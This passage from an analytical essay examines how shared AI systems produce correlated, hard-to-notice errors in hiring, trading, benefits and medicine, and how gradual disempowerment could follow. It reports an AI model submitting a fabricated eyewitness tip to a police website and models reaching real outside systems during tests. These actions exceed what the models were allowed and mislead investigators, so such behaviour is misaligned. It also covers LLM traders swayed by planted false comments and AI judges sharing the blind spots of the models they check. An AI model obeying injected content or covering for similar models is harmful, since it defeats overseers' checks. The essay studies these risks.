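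To see whether applying more widely would have helped, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of all applicants through 495 models, which gave results for 939 people. The least successful person got 52 recommendations. The researchers also simulated people applying only for jobs that shared applicants with the jobs they had really applied for. These people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. The models didn't shut out anyone in the sample completely, but someone who needs work soon may not have time for 15 more applications.

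Language models might produce more exclusion than this. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés and assumed that each firm would interview the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If 20 firms picked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If the firms used a mixture of models, about 20% would get none. If they all used the same model for the same kind of job, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Using different models would therefore prevent most of the exclusion, and some of the remaining 20% were presumably weak candidates.

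### What changes when firms have to fill their jobs

These figures count people who never get past the first screening. Hedden and Raghavan think screening matters mainly if it changes who gets hired. In their comparison, a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began.

Kim and colleagues' second hiring simulation supports this more relaxed view. Each of 30 firms had one job, and firms and applicants were matched so that no firm and applicant preferred each other to their own matches. Applicants who got jobs were happiest when all the firms used the same model, because the favourites received many offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random,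 but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

The firms themselves did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used recent models from different developers. Those models were more correlated than a random mix, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate doesn't have to be last on every list to end up without a job. Someone could be second on the lists of 90 separate algorithms and lose each job to a different person. Using separate algorithms may therefore not protect minorities, even though 90 algorithms are unlikely to share a bias that one may have against a group.

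They also argue that firms with different rankings can leave out the same person year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice. B is left out, and is left out again if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. If the firms shared a single ranking and reversed it, they would leave out someone new. This advantage depends on the shared ranking changing from time to time, which is less likely if a vendor keeps old test results on file.

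Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many. The pymetrics records partly support this, because they allowed Bommasani and colleagues to examine jobs at many employers at once. Across all the jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap that American regulators' four-fifths guideline permits. But when the team checked each job separately, about 11% of the jobs with enough data broke the guideline for Black applicants. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published only the overall comparison and found nothing of concern, so having the data in one place was not enough to reveal the problem without checking each job.

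### A limit on how much firms can lose

Firms are also free to stop sharing. The limit that Hedden and Raghavan cite, by which such firms together get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, comes from Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg. Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper with Raghavan.)

The argument starts with the people firms would hire under the best arrangement. When firms choose freely, other firms hire some of these people before their assigned firm's turn comes. If the people hired this way account for at least half the total value, the firms together have secured at least half of it.

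Otherwise, people who are still available account for more than half of the best total. Each firm could then switch to the advice it would use under the best arrangement. On average, it would hire someone at least as good as the available person it would have hired under that arrangement. But the firms have already made their best choices, so none gains by switching. They must already be getting at least half the best total.

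The second step requires that, for any two candidates, a source of advice is more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the limit weakens gradually as advice violates this condition, and disappears if advice can violate it without restriction. A lack of common sense could cause a model to violate the condition for a particular group. For example, a model that treats a year spent nursing a dying parent as idleness would usually rank people who took such a year below weaker candidates.

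The worst case is still a loss of half the possible value, which would be enormous. The limit covers only the value of the people hired, so it doesn't measure how applicants fare. It also applies to firms that can look for better advice, whereas a local benefits office usually has to use whatever system its ministry has bought.

### Learning about people who were turned away

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that institutions that share a system may stop learning. If the first few recruiters to see a good candidate's profile happen to scroll past it, a hiring platform may stop showing it, and nobody discovers the mistake.

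Hedden and Raghavan study this with a "multi-armed bandit", a mathematical problem named after slot machines. In their version, 1,000 people take turns choosing between two options with unknown success rates, and each person picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people who all see the same record may abandon it for good. Separate groups that see only their own records are unlikely to all have the same bad luck. They proved that, over a long enough run, society is more likely to identify the better option if people are split into separate groups.

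In hiring, firms can't all employ the same favourite, so they have to try other people. Separate information still did better in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, but pooling everything the separate firms knew at the start did even better. Hedden and Raghavan add that large platforms experiment on purpose, and that a few people who ignore the recommendations can provide the missing information for everyone else.

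A benefits office has neither safeguard unless somebody builds it in. It seldom hears again from the people it turns away, and other offices that use the same system don't learn about similar applicants either.

### Traders who read the same false news

Financial markets combine both effects, because traders compete but also react to the same news. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. A sensible trader buys when an asset's price is below its true value and sells when it is above, so the researchers first removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value explained. They then measured how closely the remainder matched across the 21 pairs of models.

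Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability matched more closely. A pair's average score and whether both models came from the same company together explained 47% to 58% of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on the test. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure.

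That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. With seven models and at most two from any company, only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider, which is too few to rule out an effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not 21 independent pieces of evidence. Ross and colleagues say the remainder can include well-reasoned responses to the news, so it is not the same as error.

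Their second experiment simulated a market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the others bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were copies of the model. In this market, the copies agreed because they were right, and their agreement made the market work better.

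In a third experiment, every trader that used a language model received eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the trader to use a lower figure. When all the traders used language models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. With neutral comments, every order had pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models.

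The third experiment is a harsh test, because the researchers gave all the traders the same falsehood and told them how to act on it. Each market contained only one language model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have been safer, and there were no human traders for comparison. It does show how easily agreement can change from a benefit to a danger. The traders had no company accounts to check and nobody to telephone, so they had to weigh the displayed estimate against eight confident comments, and this lack of independent facts was enough to make capable models fail together.

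Correlated failures happened before language models existed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to Ross and colleagues. They also cite a December 2025 report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. The advisers warn that as financial institutions adopt similar models for trading and managing risk, their behaviour may become more alike and harder to supervise.

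### Why better AI can fail together more completely

Kim and colleagues' study of test answers and Ross and colleagues' study of trades both suggest that more capable models are more correlated with each other. Neither result is conclusive, since tempting wrong answers may explain part of the first and the second rests on seven models. The models in both studies are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that strong models make fewer random mistakes than weak ones. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but more of a strong model's remaining mistakes come from missing facts or from habits that other strong models share.

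Whether this makes things worse depends on how fast accuracy improves. The invented figures below apply the earlier formula to 100 offices using three different generations of AI. The last column is the chance that a second office gets a case wrong if the first one does.

| Error rate | Correlation | Average number of errors | Standard deviation | Chance that a second office also errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
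| 10% | 0.3 | 10 | 16.6 | 37% |
| 8% | 0.5 | 8 | 19.3 | 54% |
| 2% | 0.7 | 2 | 11.7 | 71% |

In the second generation, the offices make fewer mistakes on average than in the first but are more exposed to a bad surprise. By the third, accuracy has improved enough that the standard deviation falls too, and almost anyone would prefer this system to the first. But when it fails, it fails at nearly every office, so someone whom one office wrongly rejects has much less chance of a different answer from the next.

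Better AI may therefore make shared failures rarer without removing them. A lack of common sense is only one possible source of structural risk, which weakens both the critics' argument and the most natural reply to it, that the problem will disappear once AI acquires common sense. The traders in Ross and colleagues' market could have had excellent judgement about ordinary life and still have believed the same false report.

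A foolish system could even support premise 3 if its mistakes were unpredictable, because different offices would then make different mistakes. But the wrong answers to the car wash question were all much alike, which suggests that real models err more consistently.

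## Why shared errors can go unnoticed

A mistake shared by 71 offices does limited damage if somebody spots it within a week, because fixing one system then fixes the decisions of all 71. Premise 4 assumes that people notice and correct errors in roughly this way, but whether they do depends a good deal on the kind of error.

### Three conditions for an unnoticed failure

An unnoticed failure here means one that meets three conditions:

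1. The output looks normal.
2. No independent record of the truth arrives soon.
3. The people harmed cannot easily make themselves heard.

Staff notice a system crash within minutes because they see a blank screen, and they call for help. A wrong weather forecast looks normal when it is issued, because "dry tomorrow" reads the same whether or not it is true. But the next day's weather provides an independent record, so forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, and people who got wet can complain.

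A wrongly refused benefit can meet all three conditions. The letter has the same wording as a correct refusal. The fact that would expose the mistake, such as the purpose of a deposit, may not be in the agency's files. The applicant knows that fact but may not know which rule caused the error. In South Africa, appeals reportedly almost never succeeded.

The more decisions a fault affects, the sooner someone needs to notice it. An office that decides 2,000 cases a week and gets 5% of them wrong will make 5,200 wrong decisions if nobody notices the fault for a year. If 71 offices of that size share the fault, together they will make about 369,000.

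A lack of common sense sometimes makes a failure easier to notice. The staff of the Stockholm café, for example, could hardly overlook 120 eggs in a kitchen without a stove. Less absurd mistakes are harder to spot because a language model's wording rarely indicates an error. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton School, told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI speaks with confidence and "carries few markers of doubt".

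### How agreement hides errors

People often look for mistakes by comparing two judgements of the same case. If two radiologists disagree about a scan, at least one of them is wrong, and a third can review it. If they agree, nobody has a reason to look again, even if both are wrong.

Suppose two institutions judge the same yes-or-no case, each is wrong with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. If their errors were independent, the chance that the first is wrong and the second right would be *p*(1 − *p*). Correlation reduces this by the covariance, *r* *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is the same, so:

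chance that they disagree = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

If the first institution has made an error, the chance that the second repeats it is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). For institutions that are wrong 5% of the time, the results are:

| Correlation (*r*) | Chance that they disagree | Chance that the second repeats the first's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 4.75% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

Each institution makes the same number of errors in every row. If the errors were independent, a comparison would expose 95% of the first institution's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.5 it would expose fewer than half, and at a correlation of 1 it would expose no mistakes by either institution.

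A manager who sees only where two systems disagree can't work out how often each is wrong. They might disagree on 4.75% of cases because each is wrong 2.4% of the time and their errors are independent. They would disagree just as often if each were wrong 10% of the time and their errors had a correlation of about 0.74.

Shared errors could make new AI look better than it is. In the earlier example of three generations of AI, the error rate fell by a fifth between the first and second generations, from 10% to 8%, while the correlation between errors rose from 0.3 to 0.5. As a result, disagreement between two offices fell by about two fifths, from 12.6% to 7.4%. A manager who used disagreement to measure quality would think the improvement was about twice as large as it was.

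Comparing decisions with the facts doesn't have this weakness. An inspector who calls applicants to ask about their deposits will find the same share of errors whether or not the offices' errors are correlated. But the inspector has to reach a conclusion independently of the system, and people who work with AI don't always do so.

### People who follow wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer without checking it. They distinguish it from handing a specific task to a tool, as someone does when using a calculator while still thinking about the problem. They also consider it broader than automation bias because it describes a general dependence on AI, not just particular errors.

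Three experiments with 1,372 people in total tested the idea, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

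The people who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their confidence in their answers was also 11.7 percentage points higher, and it wasn't significantly lower if they had received more wrong answers. Most of them seem not to have noticed the chatbot's errors.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and those who worked alone missed more than half the puzzles, so some participants would have made the same mistakes without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. Following the chatbot was also reasonable, since people have good reason to expect a chatbot to solve short puzzles. Although this one was wrong about half the time, it still raised overall accuracy to roughly 51%. Shaw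 and Nave agree that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people who had no time limit. But they were no more likely to follow wrong advice, doing so 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people without the limit. If this applies to an official with two minutes per file, the main danger of haste is that it leaves no time to work out a better answer.

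In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. This is encouraging for premise 4, because it shows that people check more carefully when they have a reason to and can see their mistakes. Still, the participants who received payment and feedback followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show which one helped.

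An official who reviews benefit decisions usually isn't told whether each decision was right, and may earn the same salary for approving the AI's output as for checking it. The official's task can also be harder than the puzzles, because the fact that matters may be missing from the file, whereas anyone can check a puzzle by thinking. But an experienced official knows more about benefits than a typical participant knows about puzzles, and might be more willing to overrule a machine.

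Warnings alone may not stop people from deferring to an AI. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *Study* (2024), people made simulated life-or-death decisions and then received random advice from a robot. About two thirds changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, although the researchers had told them that its abilities were limited and that it could be wrong.

### Whether checkers lose their skills

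Dennett worried that people who rely on machines would lose the skills they need to notice the machines' errors. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the data came from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres began using AI routinely in late 2021, but doctors still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations before and after the change.

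HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger. It remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If the fall was real, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000 they examined unaided. Each miss could go unnoticed, because the doctor reports a clear bowel, the patient has no reason to complain, and a cancer may take years to appear. The decline became visible only because the centres recorded how often doctors found adenomas and the researchers compared the rates.

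The cause is in dispute. The result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who speculated that overreliance on AI was partly responsible (Fortune, 2025). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. A few months also seems a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. Doctors might instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a habit they could perhaps unlearn.

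However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result a reassuring signal for the same kind of software. AI that points out what a doctor has overlooked could plausibly teach as well as distract. The Polish result is a reason for hospitals to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that professionals in general lose their skills.

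Even if doctors actually lose skill, care won't necessarily get worse while the software is working well, unless the hospital relies on those same doctors to catch what the software misses.

### AI systems that check each other

An institution with too many decisions for people to review may use a second AI to check the first. If each system is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 case in 400. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong in about 1 case in 38.

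Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity between models affects such checks. Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. The team therefore calculated how much two models agree beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most they could:

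similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means the models are no more alike than two independent models with the same accuracies. The full version also accounts for which wrong option each model prefers and how strongly. When two equally accurate models each give one definite answer to yes-or-no questions, the score equals the correlation *r* in the disagreement formula.

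Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers to 8,707 exam questions. Without an answer key, the judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether each answer was right. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since more accurate models also tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

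For example, a large Qwen model acting as a judge accepted as correct 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. The judge therefore ranked the weaker model higher, and it probably also accepted many wrong answers from both.

Shared errors probably go unnoticed because a judge with the same mistaken belief as the model it is judging will rate the mistake as correct. If so, an institution is worst off when both systems are confidently wrong. A version of this problem occurred in Anthropic's shop, where an AI manager shared many blind spots with the AI shopkeeper it supervised.

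The team also sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

That last conclusion is open to doubt. A tempting wrong option can make unrelated models look alike on this measure, and also on the one Kim and colleagues later used to find the same pattern. In a later analysis, Jo and colleagues gave question difficulty a much larger role. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlations and come from multiple-choice tests. The models they used are also well behind those of late 2026.

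In another experiment, they trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the smaller one made different mistakes from its own, even after the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy. An institution choosing a checker might similarly gain more from a less accurate one with different weaknesses than from a more accurate one that shares the main system's errors.

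### The case that algorithms are easier to check

Critics of premise 4 can make human institutions sound more transparent than they are. A clerk who refuses a bereaved applicant may not remember the case a month later, and can't judge it again as if for the first time. If the clerk distrusts people with a certain accent, that won't appear in any file.

An algorithm's decisions can be much easier to trace than a clerk's. An agency that has saved its system's inputs can rerun every past case. It can also change one fact at a time, for instance by removing the funeral deposit from a file to see whether the refusal becomes an approval. If it does, the agency can search for everyone it refused over a similar deposit and reopen their cases. Sharing a system hides errors from comparisons between offices, but it can also make them easier to correct. One investigation could help all 71 offices that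 share a system, while clerks' decisions might require a separate investigation in each office.

Records have already exposed problems. Researchers used the pymetrics hiring data to find gaps at particular jobs that an overall comparison had missed, and government auditors could examine automated death claims at Veterans Affairs long after the software had decided them.

An agency can easily get the requirements for this advantage wrong. It has to keep each file as it was on the day of the decision, along with the exact version of the system, which a supplier may since have replaced. It also has to know what to change, because running the same case through the same system will usually repeat the mistake. And someone with access to the records has to want to use them, which was the difficulty with Robodebt.

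The size of the archive can also be a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had got into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which record what the models wrote and did, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

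Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the filter flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. No employer could review its staff's past work so thoroughly. But a wrong refusal is harder to search for because it has no identifying mark like a web address. Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, and Goel and colleagues' results are a reason to use a different reviewer as well.

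Records can help people find an AI's errors, but people may be slow to read them, as a false police tip shows. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It submitted a made-up eyewitness account, which Anthropic found in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

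The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in notifying them "unacceptable". According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the cases of this kind that the company had identified had minimal real-world impact.

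Claude's false tip about an unsolved murder could have gone undetected for much longer. Such an account is hard to check, and a person who happened to fit the description would not have known about it. Anthropic's logs revealed it. If a human prankster had sent the same text anonymously, the police might never have learned that it was invented. This was a single tip rather than a correlated failure, and nobody had delegated a police decision to Claude.

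### Checking a sample against the facts

An agency can check a random sample of refusals instead of waiting for appeals or searching its whole archive. Someone can find out what really happened in each case by telephoning the applicant or asking for documents the system didn't have. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal. A sample of 400 would usually estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points.

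Such a sample provides a prompt, independent record of the truth, which is otherwise missing when benefits are wrongly refused. Ideally, the investigators should reach their own conclusion before they see the system's, because people in Shaw and Nave's experiments did worse after seeing a wrong answer.

A random sample may miss a fault that affects only 1 applicant in 10,000, even if every office shares it. Checking decisions is harder in medicine, because a doctor can't find out by telephone whether a patient has an adenoma, and repeating the examination costs money and carries some risk.

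For many welfare and debt decisions, though, 400 telephone calls would cost little compared with the errors they could expose. Premise 4 can therefore be true for an institution that pays for such checks, even if its AI lacks common sense, but it is much less likely to be true for one that relies on complaints or on staff who approve the system's output. An agency that gains from wrong refusals may make the calls only if a court, a legislature or an auditor requires it to.

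## Whether gradual disempowerment needs AI bodies or common sense

The four premises of the risk-lowering argument are about bad decisions and whether anyone stops them. Gradual disempowerment is a different danger, because people could lose influence over an institution even if its AI decided every case correctly. If this danger depended on AI having a body or common sense, the concession would rule it out, even if all four premises were false.

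### Six claims about human influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the gradual disempowerment hypothesis in 2025. Most earlier work on AI catastrophe was about deliberate misuse, or about AI systems that abruptly seize power. Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people could lose control without either of these, and without any sudden jump in what AI can do. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
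2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI reduces that need, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. For example, a company can use money to influence laws and then use the laws to make more money.
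6. If enough of the systems drift, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps to the point where they can't keep themselves alive.

Implicit control is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs the troops to obey. A government that depends on income tax needs people who are healthy and educated enough to earn an income. A clerk who thinks a rule is cruel can look for a reason not to apply it. The troops, the taxpayers and the clerk all have some influence without holding elected office, and they lose it if machines take over their jobs.

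People would still have their votes and money, but votes may count partly because a government that ignored them would face strikes, unpaid taxes and unreliable police. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since politicians still court them even though they rarely work or strike. However, pensioners live alongside millions of workers who expect to retire one day, so their influence doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

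None of the six claims mentions a body. But the third depends on AI replacing people, and some jobs are much harder than others for a system without a body or common sense.

### What each channel requires

People influence society through at least six channels, and the requirements for AI differ between them:

| Channel | Does AI need a body? | Does AI need grounded common sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | No | Only as much as employers insist on |
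| Manual work | Yes | Little in a factory, much more in a home |
| Culture | No | Not if people keep watching and reading |
| Taxation | Only to replace taxpayers who do physical work | The same as for the work it replaces |
| Administration and law | No | No |
| Security forces | Yes for patrols, arrests and most fighting, no for surveillance | Less if rulers mainly want obedience |

Cognitive work is a large part of the economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, separate "intelligence" tasks, which people can do virtually, from physical ones. They note that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their physical category includes surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court as well as manual labour. An AI system without a body can replace an insurance assessor who works from home if the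 employer accepts its work, although few employers have reported cutting jobs because of AI so far.

Manual work does need machines with bodies. Five million robots already work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most factory robots need little common sense, because engineers arrange the workplace around them. Humanoid robots are supposed to work in places designed for people, which is harder. Shipments of humanoids quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. Even separating two pieces of fabric is a demanding test, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), because the robot must use enough force to pick up the cloth without distorting it.

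In culture, a system without a body can already write a song about grief, and it doesn't have to understand grief for people to listen. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that beliefs that harm people could last much longer if machines did the work. Until now, a society whose beliefs stopped people from working or raising children would have shrunk or starved.

Taxation depends on the other channels. A government funded mainly by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people employed, and this reason weakens if most of its money comes from AI companies instead. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of states that are funded by oil and need little from their citizens. Norway shows that oil money need not have this effect in a country that already has strong democratic institutions. How far AI without bodies could shift the tax base depends on how much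 of the taxed work is physical.

Software can take over administrative and legal decisions without a body or common sense, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. Once MiDAS, which compared records, made fraud findings by itself, examiners could no longer exercise implicit control by dropping doubtful cases.

Security forces are a mixed case. A government needs people or machines on the street to break up a protest, and an armed drone is a kind of body. But software without a body can read messages and match faces, so fewer loyal officers can control a larger population. Soldiers' common sense also protects civilians, for instance when a soldier recognises that a crowd is a funeral procession. A government that wants to avoid attacking civilians by mistake has a reason to keep human soldiers, but one that cares mainly about obedience may prefer machines because they never refuse orders.

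The core of Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require AI to have bodies, since it applies to office work, culture, administration and law. But their most extreme outcome, in which people can't even feed or defend themselves, seems to require machines that can farm, build and fight.

### The leverage of physical workers

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence mainly because of "more competitive machine alternatives". Critics of ungrounded AI can reasonably object that if AI without a body or common sense can't compete with people, institutions will still need people, who will keep their implicit control. Physical workers might even gain leverage, because AI would make everything except their work abundant.

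Economists have modelled this situation. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half in offices and half in physical jobs, and its output is the square root of office work multiplied by physical work. With 50 units of each, output is 50, or 0.5 per worker. AI then takes over all the office work, and all 100 workers move into physical jobs. In this type of economy, physical workers earn half the income and the owners of the AI earn the other half:

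| Office work done by AI | Total output | Income per worker | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |

If AI only does as much work as the office workers it replaced, wages fall by 29%, because twice as many people are competing for physical work. Wages recover only when AI does twice as much office work as people did, and double only when it does eight times as much. In every row, workers get half of all income, down from all of it before.

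Kording and Marinescu built a more detailed model in which offices and physical workplaces also use capital, and physical work and intelligence can partly substitute for each other. In their baseline simulation, wages rise as automation begins and then fall as more workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of office work and later level off. They chose some parameters only for illustration, so the model is more useful for showing what the outcome depends on than for predicting it.

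How long this leverage lasts depends on how much physical work robots can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. In his model, the economy automates everything essential to growth, although people may keep some less essential jobs. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption to reflect Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often much harder for computers than things people find difficult, such as algebra. If some essential physical task is impossible to automate, workers keep a fixed share of income permanently, as in the table above.

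If physical work can be automated but takes much more computing than cognitive work, workers' share of income eventually falls to zero. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes 10 million times as much computing, and the available computing grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, so workers receive half of all income for about 80 years and then nothing. But the length of this period depends heavily on the growth rate. If computing doubled every year, the period would last about 23 years, the time computing would take to grow 10-million-fold, and better methods of controlling robots would shorten it further.

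Physical workers may not all benefit either. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models three groups of workers. Those whom AI can replace earn less and move to tasks it can't do. Those who benefit from using AI, such as doctors and teachers, earn more in line with output. Wages rise even faster for those whose skills go into producing AI. In this model, then, working with one's hands isn't enough to put a worker among the groups with the most bargaining power.

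Income is also an imperfect measure of leverage. A strike works best when the strikers are hard to replace. Displaced office workers could replace striking warehouse staff within days, but they would need much longer to replace electricians or surgeons.

Physical workers can also keep their jobs while losing control of them. At the Stockholm café, the AI manager Mona orders the supplies and advertises for staff. It doesn't need a body because human baristas make all the coffee. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, makes a related argument about office work. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even though a person takes part in all of it.

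The objection is therefore strong while robots remain poor at physical work, because total disempowerment is much less likely until they improve. Their physical limits protect people's influence less in offices, courts and ministries, where a machine can compete without a body.

### Competitive does not mean wise

Another problem with the objection is that AI can compete without being good. People may choose it because it is cheaper or more convenient for them, whatever it does to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI's cultural products can spread because they are cheap, even when they are worse. A publisher that can produce 1,000 bland articles for the price of one good one may make more money from the bland ones.

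This reply has limits, because a bridge that falls down is expensive for its builder, and a country that did most things badly would become poorer than its neighbours. Worse machines can therefore replace better people mainly where customers can't judge quality, have nowhere else to go or don't make the choice.

### Slopworld 2035

In Slopworld 2035, a short story published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 with a long commentary, AI weaker than people disempowers and then destroys humanity.

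It begins with a company called Vastum, which buys an architecture firm and announces that it will replace 99% of the architects with chatbots. A developer named Thom uses the chatbot to design an apartment block. The images look impressive, but the design has no boiler room, the basement is in the wrong place for the local pipes, and the building grows mould because its ventilation suits a drier climate. An architect would have known the site and argued with Thom about his worst ideas.

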